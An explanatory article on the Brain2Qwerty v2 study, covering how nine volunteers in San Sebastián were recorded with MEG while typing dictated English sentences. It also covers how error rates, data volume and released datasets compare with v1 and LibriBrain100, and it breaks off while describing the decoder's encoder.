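# The Brain2Qwerty v2 study: how nine volunteers in San Sebastián were recorded while typing, and how the decoder was tested

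## Background: the study, the scanner and the error rates

Brain2Qwerty v2 is a decoder, a model that takes a recording of a person's brain activity and outputs the text they were typing. Sensors around the head make the recording, so nobody needs surgery. FAIR, Meta's AI research group, announced the system on 29 June 2026. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each and collected about 22,000 typed sentences. Their paper, *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, reports an average word error rate (defined below) of 39%.

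The paper has twelve authors. Meta's announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), names the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language (BCBL) in San Sebastián as the company's partner. Most of the other institutions are French. *Text Without Typing*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the national research centre CNRS, the computer science institute Inria, Paris Cité University and the Adolphe de Rothschild hospital foundation. Road to VR's *Meta’s Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy* adds the universities PSL, Lille and Paris-Saclay and the brain-imaging centre NeuroSpin.

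Much the same group had already built a first version, Brain2Qwerty v1, which Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, a preprint released in February 2025. Nature Neuroscience published the paper in June 2026, the same month v2 was announced. The two papers had overlapping authors and nearly the same name, and some reports mixed them up. For example, The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) attributes to v2 a comparison of two kinds of scanner and a need to know exactly when the user presses each key, both of which belong to v1.

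### How the scanner works

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to record the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Hegazy and Gavvala (2022) explain how these fields arise in *Magnetoencephalography in clinical practice*. When one neuron signals to another, ions flow across the receiving cell's membrane and a small current runs along the inside of that cell, producing a magnetic field. The field of a single cell is far too weak to detect from outside the head. But the pyramidal cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, lie parallel to one another, so their fields add up when many of them are active at once. Physicists usually treat a patch of 10,000 to 50,000 neurons as one source, according to *Noise Optimization of Basic Signal Component Extraction for Cryogenic and On-Scalp Magnetoencephalography*.

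MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields and records them as wavy lines, one per sensor, with a resolution of about a millisecond. Unlike an MRI scanner, it emits no field and makes no picture. Its time resolution makes it suitable for studying typing. The v1 volunteers typed about 152 characters a minute, or one every 0.4 seconds. Functional MRI follows changes in blood flow that take several seconds, so it would blur together the keystrokes of a whole word.

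The brain's magnetic fields are hard to measure because they are so faint, ranging from about 10 femtotesla to 1 picotesla (a femtotesla is a millionth of a billionth of a tesla, and a picotesla is a thousand of those). The Earth's magnetic field, at roughly 50 microtesla, is some fifty million times stronger than the top of that range. Changing fields cause more trouble than steady ones, and cities have many sources of them. *Interference suppression techniques for OPM-based MEG* lists moving cars, trains and construction work, which disturb the field mostly at frequencies below 20 hertz. Lévy and colleagues kept only the part of the signal between 0.1 and 20 hertz, so a filter that removed this interference would also remove the brain activity they needed to decode typing. The scanner therefore sits in a magnetically shielded room, which keeps most outside fields away from the sensors.

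Shielding doesn't block interference from magnetic objects inside the room. An ordinary keyboard has metal springs and electronics that would show up in the recording, so the v1 team used one with non-magnetic silver springs. They also excluded one volunteer from the MEG data because of a metallic component.

Volunteers have to keep their heads as steady as possible because the sensors can't move with them. Conventional MEG uses superconducting detectors, which work only at extremely low temperatures. *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations* (Bonavolontà, Vettoliere and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.2 kelvin for the liquid helium that cools them. The helium and the sensors sit in a large insulated flask with a helmet-shaped hollow at the bottom for the volunteer's head. The flask is fixed, so if the head shifts, every sensor ends up at a different distance and angle from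 the same piece of cortex. Movement can also create false signals that are hard to tell from brain activity. Small coils fixed to the head let the operators track its position, but the volunteer still has to keep steady, which is hard while typing. Newer sensors called optically pumped magnetometers need no helium and sit directly on the scalp, so the head can move, although they still need the shielding.

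### Scalp electrodes and implants

Electroencephalography (EEG), the older and much more common method, records activity from the same neurons through electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes measure voltages produced by currents that spread through brain, skull and skin. These tissues conduct differently, which distorts the pattern of voltages, whereas magnetic fields pass through them almost unchanged. According to Hegazy and Gavvala, more than 10 square centimetres of cortex must be active together before EEG detects anything, compared with about 6 for MEG. MEG is best at detecting sources in the folds of the cortex and poor at detecting those on the crests between folds, where EEG does well. EEG also needs neither helium nor a shielded room, so a decoder that worked with it would be much easier to put in someone's home.

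Implanted electrodes avoid the problem of distance because a surgeon places them on or in the cortex, close to the neurons they record. The closest surgical counterpart to Brain2Qwerty is probably the system that Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*. Two people with paralysis attempted the finger movements of typing on a QWERTY keyboard while the implant recorded their brain activity. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* gives a top speed of 22 words a minute. As few as 30 calibration sentences were enough for accurate decoding, whereas the v2 team collected around 2,400 sentences per volunteer. Calibration sentences and training sentences aren't quite the same thing, but the gap gives some idea of how much cleaner the signal is inside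 the skull. Implants require brain surgery, which risks bleeding and infection, and it is difficult to keep electrodes working in living tissue for years.

### What the first version did

For v1, Lévy and colleagues recruited 35 healthy, right-handed Spanish speakers at BCBL. They recorded 20 with EEG and 20 with MEG, including five with both, for about an hour per method. Each volunteer read a Spanish sentence one word at a time, waited a second and a half, and typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. The decoder worked on half-second windows, from 0.2 seconds before each keystroke to 0.3 seconds after it. One neural network extracted the brain pattern in each window, a second refined the character predictions using the rest of the sentence, and a simple language model (a model of which text is likely), trained on Spanish Wikipedia, corrected the result. In the preprint, v1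 got 32% of characters wrong on average with MEG and 67% with EEG. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives the journal version's figures for the same experiment as 29% and 65%.

In the preprint, individual error rates varied widely around the averages, from 19% to 45% with MEG. The best EEG volunteer had an error rate of 61%. Every MEG volunteer therefore did better than every EEG volunteer, which suggests a real advantage for MEG, but the recording method wasn't the only difference. The MEG scanner had 306 channels and the EEG cap 64, and the two groups were mostly different people.

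The larger limitation of v1 is that it needed keystroke times from the keyboard to cut the recording into half-second windows. The decoder therefore didn't have to detect where one keystroke ended and the next began. It also received exactly one window per character, so the number of windows gave it the sentence's length. A person who cannot press keys produces no keystroke times. Version 2 drops this requirement and works from a continuous recording, which researchers call asynchronous decoding.

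### Counting errors by character and by word

Two measures recur in everything written about Brain2Qwerty. Both count the smallest number of edits that would turn the decoder's output into the target sentence, then divide by the length of the target:

**Character error rate (CER)** = (substituted + deleted + inserted characters) / characters in the target

**Word error rate (WER)** = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the target

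Take an invented target, "the train leaves at nine". It has five words and, with the spaces, 24 characters. Here is how three faulty outputs would score:

| Output | Character edits | CER | Word edits | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the train leaves at nice | 1 | 4% | 1 | 20% |
| the train leavesat nine | 1 | 4% | 2 | 40% |
| the plane leaves at nine | 4 | 17% | 1 | 20% |

In the first row, a single wrong letter barely raises the CER, but the WER counts the whole word as wrong. In the second, a single missing space produces two word errors, because "leaves" becomes a wrong word and "at" disappears. The third output would mislead a reader most, because nothing about it looks wrong, but its WER is no higher than that of the first. Neither measure accounts for how badly an error damages the meaning.

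Meta's announcement uses "word accuracy", which is 100% minus the WER, so a WER of 39% becomes an accuracy of 61%. This measure is slightly stricter than the share of words decoded correctly, because extra words also count as errors. A decoder that adds enough extra words can have a WER above 100%.

Brain2Qwerty v1's 29% is a character error rate (CER) and v2's 39% is a word error rate (WER), so the figures don't show that the newer system is worse. Madishetty (2026), in *Myovox*, tabulates both systems and points out that the v1 paper reports only the CER. As a rough calculation, if 29% of characters were wrong and the errors fell at random, a five-letter word would be entirely correct with probability 0.71⁵, or about 18%, and the WER would be around 82%. Real errors cluster, so the true WER would be lower, but it is usually still considerably higher than the CER.

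The error rates also depend on which text the decoder's output is compared with. Lévy and colleagues scored v1 against the sentence the volunteer was supposed to type, even if the volunteer mistyped it. One volunteer, asked for EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS ("the benefit outweighs the risks"), typed EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS. All ten slips are one key to the left of the right one, as if the right hand had been resting in the wrong place. The volunteer's own typing, scored the same way, has a CER of 32% and a WER of 100%, while the decoder produced the intended sentence without an error. That is better for communication, but it also means that the score partly reflects the language model's knowledge of Spanish.

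### What to ask of a decoding study

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing who typed and what they typed. The v1 team accepted only people who could type dictated words with at least 80% accuracy on a keyboard hidden under a cardboard box, and gave them plain statements of five to eight words to type. Less practised typists or freer sentences might well have led to higher error rates. The amount of recording matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy keeps improving with more data, so if one study records each person for an hour and another for ten, part of the difference between their results comes from recording time.

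A reader also needs to know what the decoder was given during the test, such as keystroke times, and whether it had already seen the test sentences in training, in which case it could score well by recognising them. For v1, Lévy and colleagues grouped similar sentences and kept each group entirely inside or outside the training set. To interpret the scores, a reader needs to know which error rate the paper reports, what target it is measured against and how it is averaged. The v1 paper averages the error rates of individual sentences, so a mistake in a short sentence counts more than the same mistake in a long one.

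A decoder can be tested offline, on stored recordings, where it can use the whole sentence before choosing any letter, or online, while the person is still in the scanner. Accounts disagree on whether v2 can run online. Meta describes a pipeline "capable of real-time sentence decoding", while the news site The Decoder reports that real-time capability is still missing.

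## The volunteers and what they did in the scanner

The nine volunteers for Brain2Qwerty v2 were healthy. They typed in San Sebastián, according to a Gizmodo report cited by The Next Web. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues and Meta's announcement give the number of volunteers but don't mention age, sex, handedness, native language, typing skill or ethics approval, details that such texts often omit.

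A recruitment notice from BCBL probably supplies some of the missing details. In Parke's *How does the brain process language during writing?*, an undated post on a Basque website, the centre seeks native English speakers to listen to sentences and type them out over ten MEG sessions. The post mentions BCBL's collaboration with Meta, names Svetlana Pinet as head of the research and gives d.nieto as the contact address. Pinet and Daniel Nieto both co-wrote the v2 paper. The post doesn't mention Brain2Qwerty, so the link is an inference, but the task, the scanner and the people all match. Ten sessions of about an hour would also give the ten hours per person that Meta reports.

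If the notice does belong to v2, applicants first took a typing test of 10 to 15 minutes, for €6, and only those who were fast and accurate enough went on to the scanner. BCBL paid €12 an hour for the sessions and a €200 bonus for completing the study, which is more than the €120 a volunteer would earn for ten hours of typing. A large bonus makes sense for a study that needs many hours from the same person, because someone who leaves after three sessions provides only a small part of the data. Volunteers also had a short MRI scan, and the usual exclusions applied, such as metal implants.

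Lévy and colleagues describe the v1 group more fully. Women made up 77% of it, the average age was about 32, everyone gave informed consent, and the local ethics committee approved the study. The same centre probably followed similar procedures for v2. It is harder to guess whether the v2 volunteers were all right-handed. The v1 team accepted only right-handers, whose brains are easier to compare because nearly all of them process language mainly in the left hemisphere. A group of nine that included left-handers would vary more.

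Volunteers in both studies were selected for typing ability. In v1, the cardboard box over the keyboard tested whether people could type without looking at their hands. Skilled typists also tend to use the same finger for the same key, which should make the brain activity for each letter more consistent. Someone who types with two fingers and looks down for each key would probably be harder to decode.

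### One trial, step by step

In each v2 trial, according to The Decoder, the volunteer hears a sentence, pauses briefly, and types it without seeing the text on a screen. The decoder receives only the brain activity from the typing phase. Activity from the listening phase would contain the brain's response to the spoken words, so a decoder that used it would not be decoding typing alone.

BCBL's notice and The Decoder both report that the volunteers listened to the sentences. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) says they saw and memorised them, but that was the v1 task. The same article also presents v1's error rates for MEG and EEG as results of the new system.

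Neither Meta nor The Decoder gives the length of the pause. The v2 total of about 22,000 sentences in 90 hours works out to about one every 15 seconds, if the hours include listening, waiting and breaks. The v1 team collected about 5,000 sentences in 21.5 hours of MEG, which is about the same rate, so a v2 trial probably takes about as long as a v1 trial did.

Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, a companion paper to v1 on how the brain produces typed language, describe the v1 trial in detail:

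1. A sentence appears one word at a time, in black capitals on a grey background. Each word stays on the screen for between 465 and 665 milliseconds.
2. A cross replaces the last word for 1.5 seconds, while the volunteer holds the sentence in memory.
3. The cross disappears and the volunteer starts typing. The screen shows only a small black square, which turns by 10 degrees with each keystroke.
4. The next sentence begins after a one-second interval.

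Each session had two blocks of 64 sentences, and the volunteers had a break every 16 sentences. They also practised on four extra sentences, which the researchers left out of the analysis. They could see what they typed in the first two practice sentences.

Typing a sentence took 5.7 seconds on average according to Lévy and colleagues, and 4.7 seconds according to the companion paper. A v1 sentence had around 38 characters, so the volunteers pressed a key every 0.12 to 0.15 seconds. The v1 paper gives a much slower speed of 152 characters a minute, but this seems to be an average over the whole recording, including reading and waiting, since 193,000 characters in 21.5 hours works out at 150 a minute. At the faster speed, the half-second window that v1 cut around each keystroke also contained two or three neighbouring keystrokes. Decoding typing therefore requires separating the brain activity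 associated with several finger movements that overlap in time.

The v1 keyboard was a QWERTY model that HybridMojo makes for MRI scanners. Its shift, space bar and backspace keys had springs, which the team replaced with non-magnetic silver ones. The keyboard stood on a stable platform about 70 centimetres from the sensors. BCBL quite possibly used it again for v2, since an ordinary keyboard would still have disturbed the recording.

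The scanner didn't need to change for a listening task, because it can play sounds as well as show images. BCBL's *MEG* (2019) lists a Megin Triux Neo with 306 sensors, the same number as in v1. Volunteers can sit or lie down in it, and in v1 they sat a metre from the screen.

The v1 researchers asked volunteers to type as accurately as possible and not to correct anything with backspace, so their mistakes stayed in the text. Lévy and colleagues removed sentences with more than ten typing errors, fewer than 5% of the total. The v2 volunteers couldn't see their text either, so they would have had trouble correcting it even if the rules allowed it.

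### The sentences

The v2 sentences were in English, not Spanish as in v1. *Text Without Typing* states this, BCBL asked for native English speakers in its notice, and The Decoder quotes an English target sentence, "cars are not allowed on this road".

Switching from Spanish to English has some practical advantages. Spanish uses accent marks, which the v1 team had to ask volunteers to leave out. Language models have generally been trained on more English than Spanish text, which helps a decoder that uses one to write the final sentence. But native English speakers who type well are harder to find in San Sebastián than native Spanish speakers, which may be one reason the group was so small.

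For v1, the researchers wrote 128 different declarative sentences of five to eight words, each with a subject, a verb and an object. The subject and object could be as short as "the data" or include a modifier, as in "the general data" or "the data of the transaction". The sentences were correct but odd Spanish, such as LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS ("the theories reduce the numbers") and LA CIENCIA DE LA IDEA ROMPE LA VISION ("the science of the idea breaks the vision"). Lévy and colleagues compare the size of their vocabulary to the 372 different words in an earlier implant study.

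The 20 people in the MEG group typed about 5,000 sentences in total, or 250 each, so each person typed the full set about twice on average. Repetition gives a decoder several examples of the same word, which helps when there is only an hour of recording per person, but the narrow set also makes the text easier to guess. Nearly every noun in these sentences follows a determiner like EL, LA or LOS, and v1 got only 17% of the characters in determiners wrong before the language model made its corrections. The error rate was 68% for words that never occurred in training. Those words also tended to be rare, so unusual letters and spellings may explain part of the difference.

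The v2 sentences were far more varied, according to The Decoder. "Cars are not allowed on this road," for example, has a negation and no object, so it wouldn't fit the v1 template. It is also something a person might say. This variety makes decoding harder, since the decoder can rely less on a fixed pattern, but it also makes the result more useful, because people need more than 128 sentences to communicate.

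The figure of 22,000 sentences counts every time a volunteer typed a sentence, including any repeats. Each volunteer typed about 2,400, so there were at most about 2,400 different sentences if all nine used the same list, and 22,000 if each had a separate list without repeats. Neither the abstract nor Meta's announcement gives the number of different sentences, their source or their length. The number of different sentences affects how much variety the decoder learned from and whether test sentences could also have appeared in its training data.

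### Reasons for the design, and what it costs

Typing is a useful way to study language with MEG because speech is very hard to record. In Parke's *Meta and BCBL collaborate to boost AI in neuroscience*, Pinet explains that "moving the mouth and tongue greatly corrupts the neuroimaging signals". The facial muscles are close to the sensors, while the hands are farther away. Speakers also hear their own voices, so brain activity for producing words mixes with activity for hearing them.

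The disadvantage of typing is that every letter comes with a finger movement. In their companion paper, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the patterns they found for letters represent the letters themselves or the movements needed to type them. A decoder could work well either way for someone who can type, but the difference matters a great deal for someone who can't move.

The published descriptions of v2 give no reason for the change from reading to hearing. A plausible one is that volunteers who have just read a sentence may still have its spelling in mind while typing, whereas those who have heard it must work out the spelling, which is closer to typing their own thoughts. This would suit the aim, given in BCBL's notice, of finding out how an idea turns into words, letters and movements.

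People who hear a sentence before typing it can mishear a word, or hear it correctly and misspell it. Misspelling is more likely in English than in Spanish, because English spelling follows pronunciation less closely. "Their" and "there" sound the same, for example, so a volunteer who is concentrating on remembering the sentence may type the wrong one. If the researchers score the output against the original sentence, a decoder that correctly reproduces what the volunteer typed is then marked wrong.

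The pause gives the brain's response to the sentence time to fade before typing begins. In v1, each word on the screen produced a response at the back of the head within 100 to 200 milliseconds, so 1.5 seconds was long enough for that response to pass. The volunteers still had to remember the sentence, however. The companion paper reports increased activity at the sides of the head during the wait, and information about a word was detectable up to 1.5 seconds before the volunteer typed it. Some of this may be silent rehearsal. A person copying a sentence probably rehearses it more than a person making one up, so the recordings may contain clearer traces of upcoming words than ordinary typing would produce.

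Hiding the text removes another source of information. If letters appeared on the screen, a decoder might learn to recognise the brain's response to seeing them. The volunteer's eyes would also move along the line, which would show how far into the sentence they were. In v1, the rotating square confirmed each keystroke without revealing which key it was, and kept the eyes on the centre of the screen.

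The drawback was that the volunteers couldn't see what they typed. One typed EK BENEFUCUI for EL BENEFICIO and continued the mistake to the end of the sentence. With the letters visible, that volunteer would have noticed after the first word. People typing on their own computers can see such mistakes and go back, so they leave fewer errors uncorrected than people typing with the screen hidden.

When volunteers copy a given sentence, the researchers know what they meant to type. If volunteers composed their own sentences, the researchers would have only the typed text and often couldn't tell a typing error from an unusual choice of words. Copying also lets the researchers decide in advance which sentences to keep for testing. But people who compose their own sentences also have to decide what to say, so they stop to think, change their minds halfway through and type at an uneven pace. The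 v1 volunteers typed each sentence in one short burst, and v2 also gave people a complete sentence before they started. The error rate on copied sentences could therefore be lower than it would be on composed ones, and measuring the difference would require a separate test.

### What can go wrong during recording

A volunteer can misremember the sentence. In v1, one person had to type EL PROCESADOR EJECUTA LA INSTRUCCION ("the processor executes the instruction") and typed ORDENADOR EJECUTA LA INSTRUCCION. *Ordenador* means "computer", so this person kept the meaning but changed the word and dropped the article. The typed version is seven edits away from the original, under the limit of ten errors, so it stayed in the data with PROCESADOR as the correct answer. A slip like this is easy to spot in the keystroke log because the result is usually a real word with a similar meaning. Natural sentences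 are easier to remember than odd ones, which should have helped in v2, but some of that benefit would disappear if the sentences were also longer.

Ordinary typing errors are much more common. They made up 3.9% of keystrokes in v1, and 65% of sentences contained at least one. Lévy and colleagues matched each typed sentence to the original and labelled every keystroke with both the key the volunteer pressed and the key they should have pressed. Their analyses use the correct key unless they state otherwise. When a volunteer hits K instead of L, the decoder therefore learns to associate the brain activity for pressing K with the letter L.

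This makes one v1 result hard to interpret. Before the language model's corrections, the decoder got 38% of correctly typed characters wrong and 65% of mistyped ones. The authors suggest that decoding gets worse when the movement is inaccurate. That may be true, and the volunteers did hesitate around their mistakes, with the gaps between keystrokes growing from 50 to 114 milliseconds. But if the scoring used the intended key, as in their other analyses, a decoder that followed the fingers perfectly would still get every mistyped character wrong. Scoring the same output against both the typed and the intended text would separate these explanations, and would be just as useful for v2.

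Head movement is harder to see in the data. The v1 team used five coils to measure head position at the start of each session, so the coils wouldn't have registered a volunteer slowly sinking in the chair later. *DECOMEG*, BCBL's description of the public v1 dataset, also mentions head-position videos and eye tracking, which the centre left out of the release to protect the volunteers' privacy. Head position also varies across each person's ten sessions, because the head never sits in exactly the same place in the helmet twice. If this affected v2, the decoder would be less accurate on a session not used in training.

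Eye movements produce signals that the sensors at the front of the helmet are close enough to pick up. The v1 team recorded the eyes and the heartbeat on separate channels. One way to check whether eye movements reveal the text is to train a decoder on the eye channels alone and see if it guesses better than chance. Choosing people who can type without looking down reduces this risk, since a glance at the keyboard before each letter would be an obvious clue.

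Fatigue is a bigger concern for v2 than for v1, because typing dictated sentences for ten hours is tedious. At the average pace, an hour-long session contains about 240 sentences. Tired volunteers are likely to move around more, forget more words and press more wrong keys, so typing errors should rise towards the end of a session. According to BCBL's notice, the sessions take place over several weeks and volunteers can choose flexible times, which should prevent the worst fatigue. Practice reduces errors as people get used to typing without seeing the text. Plotting typing errors against time, within each session and across all ten, would show whether fatigue or practice had the stronger effect on each volunteer.

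## How much was recorded, and what has been released

The nine volunteers spent ten hours each in the scanner, or 90 hours in total, and together typed about 22,000 sentences, an average of about 2,440 per person. The Decoder correctly reports 22,000 as the group total, but some coverage has treated it as the number each person typed. Nobody could have typed that many in ten hours, because it would mean finishing a sentence every 1.6 seconds.

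Typing can't have filled all 90 hours, although Meta writes that the recordings took place "while actively typing". The recordings average about 15 seconds per sentence, and listening, waiting and breaks presumably took up much of that time. The v1 volunteers typed a sentence in about five seconds. At that speed, the 22,000 sentences in v2 would take about 30 hours to type, or more if they were longer than those in v1. The decoder works from this typing portion of the recordings.

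### How v2 compares with v1

The 20 v1 MEG volunteers typed about 5,100 sentences in 21.5 hours, an average of about 255 each. The v2 study collected nearly ten times as many sentences per person, but only about four times as many in total, because it had fewer than half as many volunteers.

Each person in v2 provided about ten times as much training data as each person in v1, but the combined set is only about four times the size of v1's. *Text Without Typing* explains that the v2 team trained on all nine people's recordings together. InfoQ quotes the entrepreneur Tory Green, who attributes the improvement in v2 almost entirely to "10x more training data", which is the per-person figure. The two versions also differ in language, sentences and architecture, so comparing their scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

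The v1 averages are also slightly off. BCBL's documentation for the v1 dataset gives 0.93 hours of MEG per participant, but 20 people at that rate would total 18.6 hours, not 21.5. The difference is probably because three people came back for more sessions and received new subject numbers. Without the volunteer who had a metallic implant, the dataset has 23 subject numbers, and 23 times 0.93 hours is close to the total. Those numbers belong to only 19 people, who averaged about 1.1 hours and 270 sentences each, so the increase per person is closer to ninefold.

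### The scanner and its settings

Neither the v2 abstract nor Meta's announcement names the scanner. It was very probably the Megin Triux Neo, the only MEG machine BCBL lists among its equipment. The Triux Neo has 306 sensors (102 magnetometers and 204 planar gradiometers), the same mix as in v1.

A magnetometer measures the magnetic field at one spot. A planar gradiometer measures how much the field differs between two spots a short distance apart. A passing lorry produces nearly the same field at both spots, so the difference is close to zero. The field from a patch of cortex just below the helmet changes noticeably over that distance. Gradiometers therefore pick up less outside interference, but they are less sensitive to activity deep in the brain. The BCBL facility also uses active shielding, which counteracts outside fields, and a program called MaxFilter, which removes remaining noise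 from the recordings.

Zhang and colleagues give the v1 settings in their companion paper. The scanner took 1,000 samples a second from each sensor and filtered out frequencies below 0.1 hertz and above 330 hertz during recording. The lower limit removes slow drifts. The upper limit is needed because 1,000 samples a second can represent frequencies only up to 500 hertz, and anything faster would appear as a false slower wave. If v2 used the same settings, its 306 sensors produced 306,000 numbers a second, or nearly 100 billion over the 90 hours.

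The v2 settings and the method of tracking head position are unconfirmed. Measuring head position only at the start of each session, as in v1, would be a bigger weakness in v2 because the decoder has to combine many more hours of recordings from each person. The number of sessions is also uncertain, but it was ten if the centre's recruitment notice was for v2. The public v2 training code may well contain some of these details, since it has to load and filter the recordings.

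BCBL charges outside non-profit organisations €500 an hour for scanner time and companies €1,000. A typical session takes an hour and a half, so ninety sessions would cost €67,500 at the lower rate and €135,000 at the higher one, or roughly three to six euros per sentence. BCBL was a partner in the study, so Meta may have paid something quite different. At the rates in the recruitment notice, the nine volunteers would receive just under €2,900 in total. According to The Decoder, the v2 researchers regard more recordings as a straightforward way to improve accuracy, but ten times as many would cost around a million euros at these prices.

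### Few people for many hours

Recording a few people at length shows how accurate a decoder can become when it has plenty of data from its user. Recording 90 people for an hour each would have taken the same 90 hours and shown much better how accuracy varies between people and how well the decoder would probably work for someone new. The v1 team wanted to compare MEG with EEG, so it made sense to spread the recording time over more people.

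There was good reason to expect long recordings to help. Stéphane d'Ascoli, a co-author of both Brain2Qwerty papers, and colleagues had compared decoding across several datasets in *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*. Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LibriBrain100* that the earlier study got its best single-word results, by a substantial margin, from the dataset with the most hours per person, even though others had more hours in total. That dataset had ten hours from each of three people, the same amount per person as v2. Several other collections have 27 to 96 people with less than two hours each.

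Another hour of recording from the same person probably helps more than an hour from a new person because brains fold differently. The same finger movement can produce different patterns across the sensors in two people, even if the same part of the cortex is active. A decoder trained on many people has to learn what their patterns have in common, and an hour from each may not be enough to learn what is specific to each person.

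The drawback is that nine people say little about everyone else. The uncertainty in an average is roughly the spread between people divided by the square root of their number. If the spread is the same, an average over nine people is about one and a half times as uncertain as an average over 20:

√20 / √9 ≈ 1.5

Recording each of the nine for longer makes their individual scores more precise, but it doesn't reduce this part of the uncertainty.

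The small group also makes it hard to rule out that the decoder fails for some people. If it failed for 28% of people like the volunteers, it would still work well for everyone in a random group of nine about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). For a group of 20, the corresponding failure rate is 14%. The true uncertainty is greater because the volunteers weren't a random sample, even of typists.

Ten hours of recording is also a lot to ask of a patient before a device becomes useful. Mantegna and colleagues, who consider 80 hours per user impractical, took a model already trained on other recordings and trained it further on labelled examples. This made up for much of the shortage of data from each new person. Their model recognised heard words, so the result may not carry over to typing. The v2 team could test this by training the decoder on data from eight volunteers and adding only half an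 hour from the ninth.

### A dataset of similar size

LibriBrain100, a dataset that Mantegna and colleagues collected at the University of Oxford, contains 104.2 hours of MEG, 16% more than v2, recorded with the same model of scanner that BCBL has. One person, "subject zero", provided 80.5 hours, and the other 32 provided about 44 minutes each.

All the volunteers listened to recorded English speech. Subject zero heard every Sherlock Holmes book, which took 68 hours, as well as 30 podcast stories and two sets of sentences that speech researchers often use. The others heard two chapters of Sherlock Holmes.

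| | v1, MEG only | v2 | LibriBrain100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Typing in Spanish | Typing in English | Listening to English |
| People | 20 (19 after exclusion) | 9 | 33 |
| Total hours | 21.5 | 90 | 104.2 |
| Hours per person | About 1.1 | 10 | 80.5 for one, 0.7 for the rest |
| Sentences typed | 5,100 | 22,000 | None |
| Recordings public | Yes | No | Yes |

The two datasets have similar hours of recording, but LibriBrain100 contains far more words. At a typical audiobook speed of 150 words a minute, 104 hours comes to more than 900,000 words. If the v2 sentences average seven words, like the one about cars on the road, the volunteers typed about 150,000. Listening yields more words per hour because nearly every minute contains speech and participants don't have to memorize sentences or pause between them.

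LibriBrain100 can't replace the v2 recordings, however, because a decoder trained on it learns how the brain responds to speech and has no keystrokes to predict. Its main test is also much easier in some ways than writing out a sentence. The decoder receives the time a word began, ranks 50 candidate words, and gets credit if the right one is in its top ten. That score can't be compared directly with v2's word error rate.

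### What outsiders can use

Meta has released the training code for both versions of Brain2Qwerty, and BCBL has released the v1 recordings. The Brain2Qwerty dataset on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets, is from v1, with Spanish sentences and about an hour of MEG per person. InfoQ mistakenly reports that the v2 training data can be downloaded there. Meta promised only the v1 dataset in its announcement, and *Text Without Typing* also reports that the public data come from v1.

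As of December 2026, the v2 recordings still appear to be unavailable. They may be released once a journal publishes the paper, since the v1 data became public only in the month the journal version appeared, 16 months after the preprint. Meta has also set up a $5 million fund for open datasets of brain recordings, enough to pay for several thousand hours of MEG at BCBL's prices.

The v1 release takes up about 262 gigabytes and includes MEG and EEG recordings. Besides the typing blocks, the MEG folders contain a "tapping localizer", probably a short recording of finger taps that helps researchers find the brain activity behind the movements. Separate logs hold the sentences and the time of every keystroke. Meta's code aligns these logs with the brain recordings and produces a table with one row for each keystroke, word and sentence.

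BCBL left out the MRI scans of the volunteers' heads, as well as the videos and eye tracking. Without the scans, outsiders can't locate the activity in each person's cortex as precisely as the original team could. They can still train and test decoders, which need only the sensor readings and the logs. The licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, allows anyone to share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. *LibriBrain2*, the newer part of LibriBrain100, has the same licence.

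*MEG2text* (2026) shows how other researchers can use public recordings. It started with MEG-XL, an existing model that compares brain activity with a numerical representation of each candidate word and ranks the words by similarity. The researchers retrained it on LibriBrain100 and found that some words never made the top ten, even though their scores contained useful information. Suppose "moor" scores 0.3 when the listener hears it and 0.1 otherwise, while ten other words always score at least 0.4. The score indicates when the listener hears "moor", but the word never makes the top ten. An average accuracy figure would not reveal this problem, and the researchers needed the recordings to find it and design a better decoder.

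Nobody outside the v2 team can examine v2's errors in the same way. Outside researchers can read the code, check it for mistakes and run it on the v1 recordings, but poor results there wouldn't refute the 39% word error rate. According to The Decoder, the v2 researchers say that decoding without keystroke times works only because they had ten times more data per person and more varied sentences. The v1 dataset has neither. A proper replication would need either the v2 recordings or new volunteers willing to type for about ten hours each.

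## How the recordings were used to train the decoder

Brain2Qwerty v2 is a chain of three neural networks. An encoder turns the MEG signal into characters, an aligner combines its output into words, and a language model produces the final sentence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the system's accuracy partly to this design, in which deep learning replaces the hand-built steps that earlier pipelines used to detect events such as keystrokes.

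*Text Without Typing* describes each network's inputs and outputs. Some of the technical details come from Madishetty, whose system, Myovox, has much the same structure and turns electrical signals from the facial muscles into text.

| Part | Input | Output | Goal in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Continuous MEG signal | Characters, and an embedding for each | High probability for the correct sequence of characters |
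| Aligner | Character embeddings | One embedding per word | Similarity to the language model's own embedding of the correct word |
| Language model (Qwen3-4B) | Characters and word embeddings | The sentence | High probability for the correct sentence |

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a network computes for a letter or a word. Items that the network treats as similar get similar lists.

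### From brain signal to characters

The test sentence "cars are not allowed on this road" has 33 characters including spaces, so a volunteer typing at the v1 speed would need four to five seconds to type it. The encoder receives the signals from all the sensors over that time.

The signals first pass through a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the recording. Each filter responds to a short pattern, such as a brief rise at a particular group of sensors. The results then go to a conformer, a network that alternates convolution with attention. Attention lets the network combine information from moments that are far apart. This is useful because the brain activity for neighbouring keystrokes overlaps and the rest of a word helps to identify an unclear letter.

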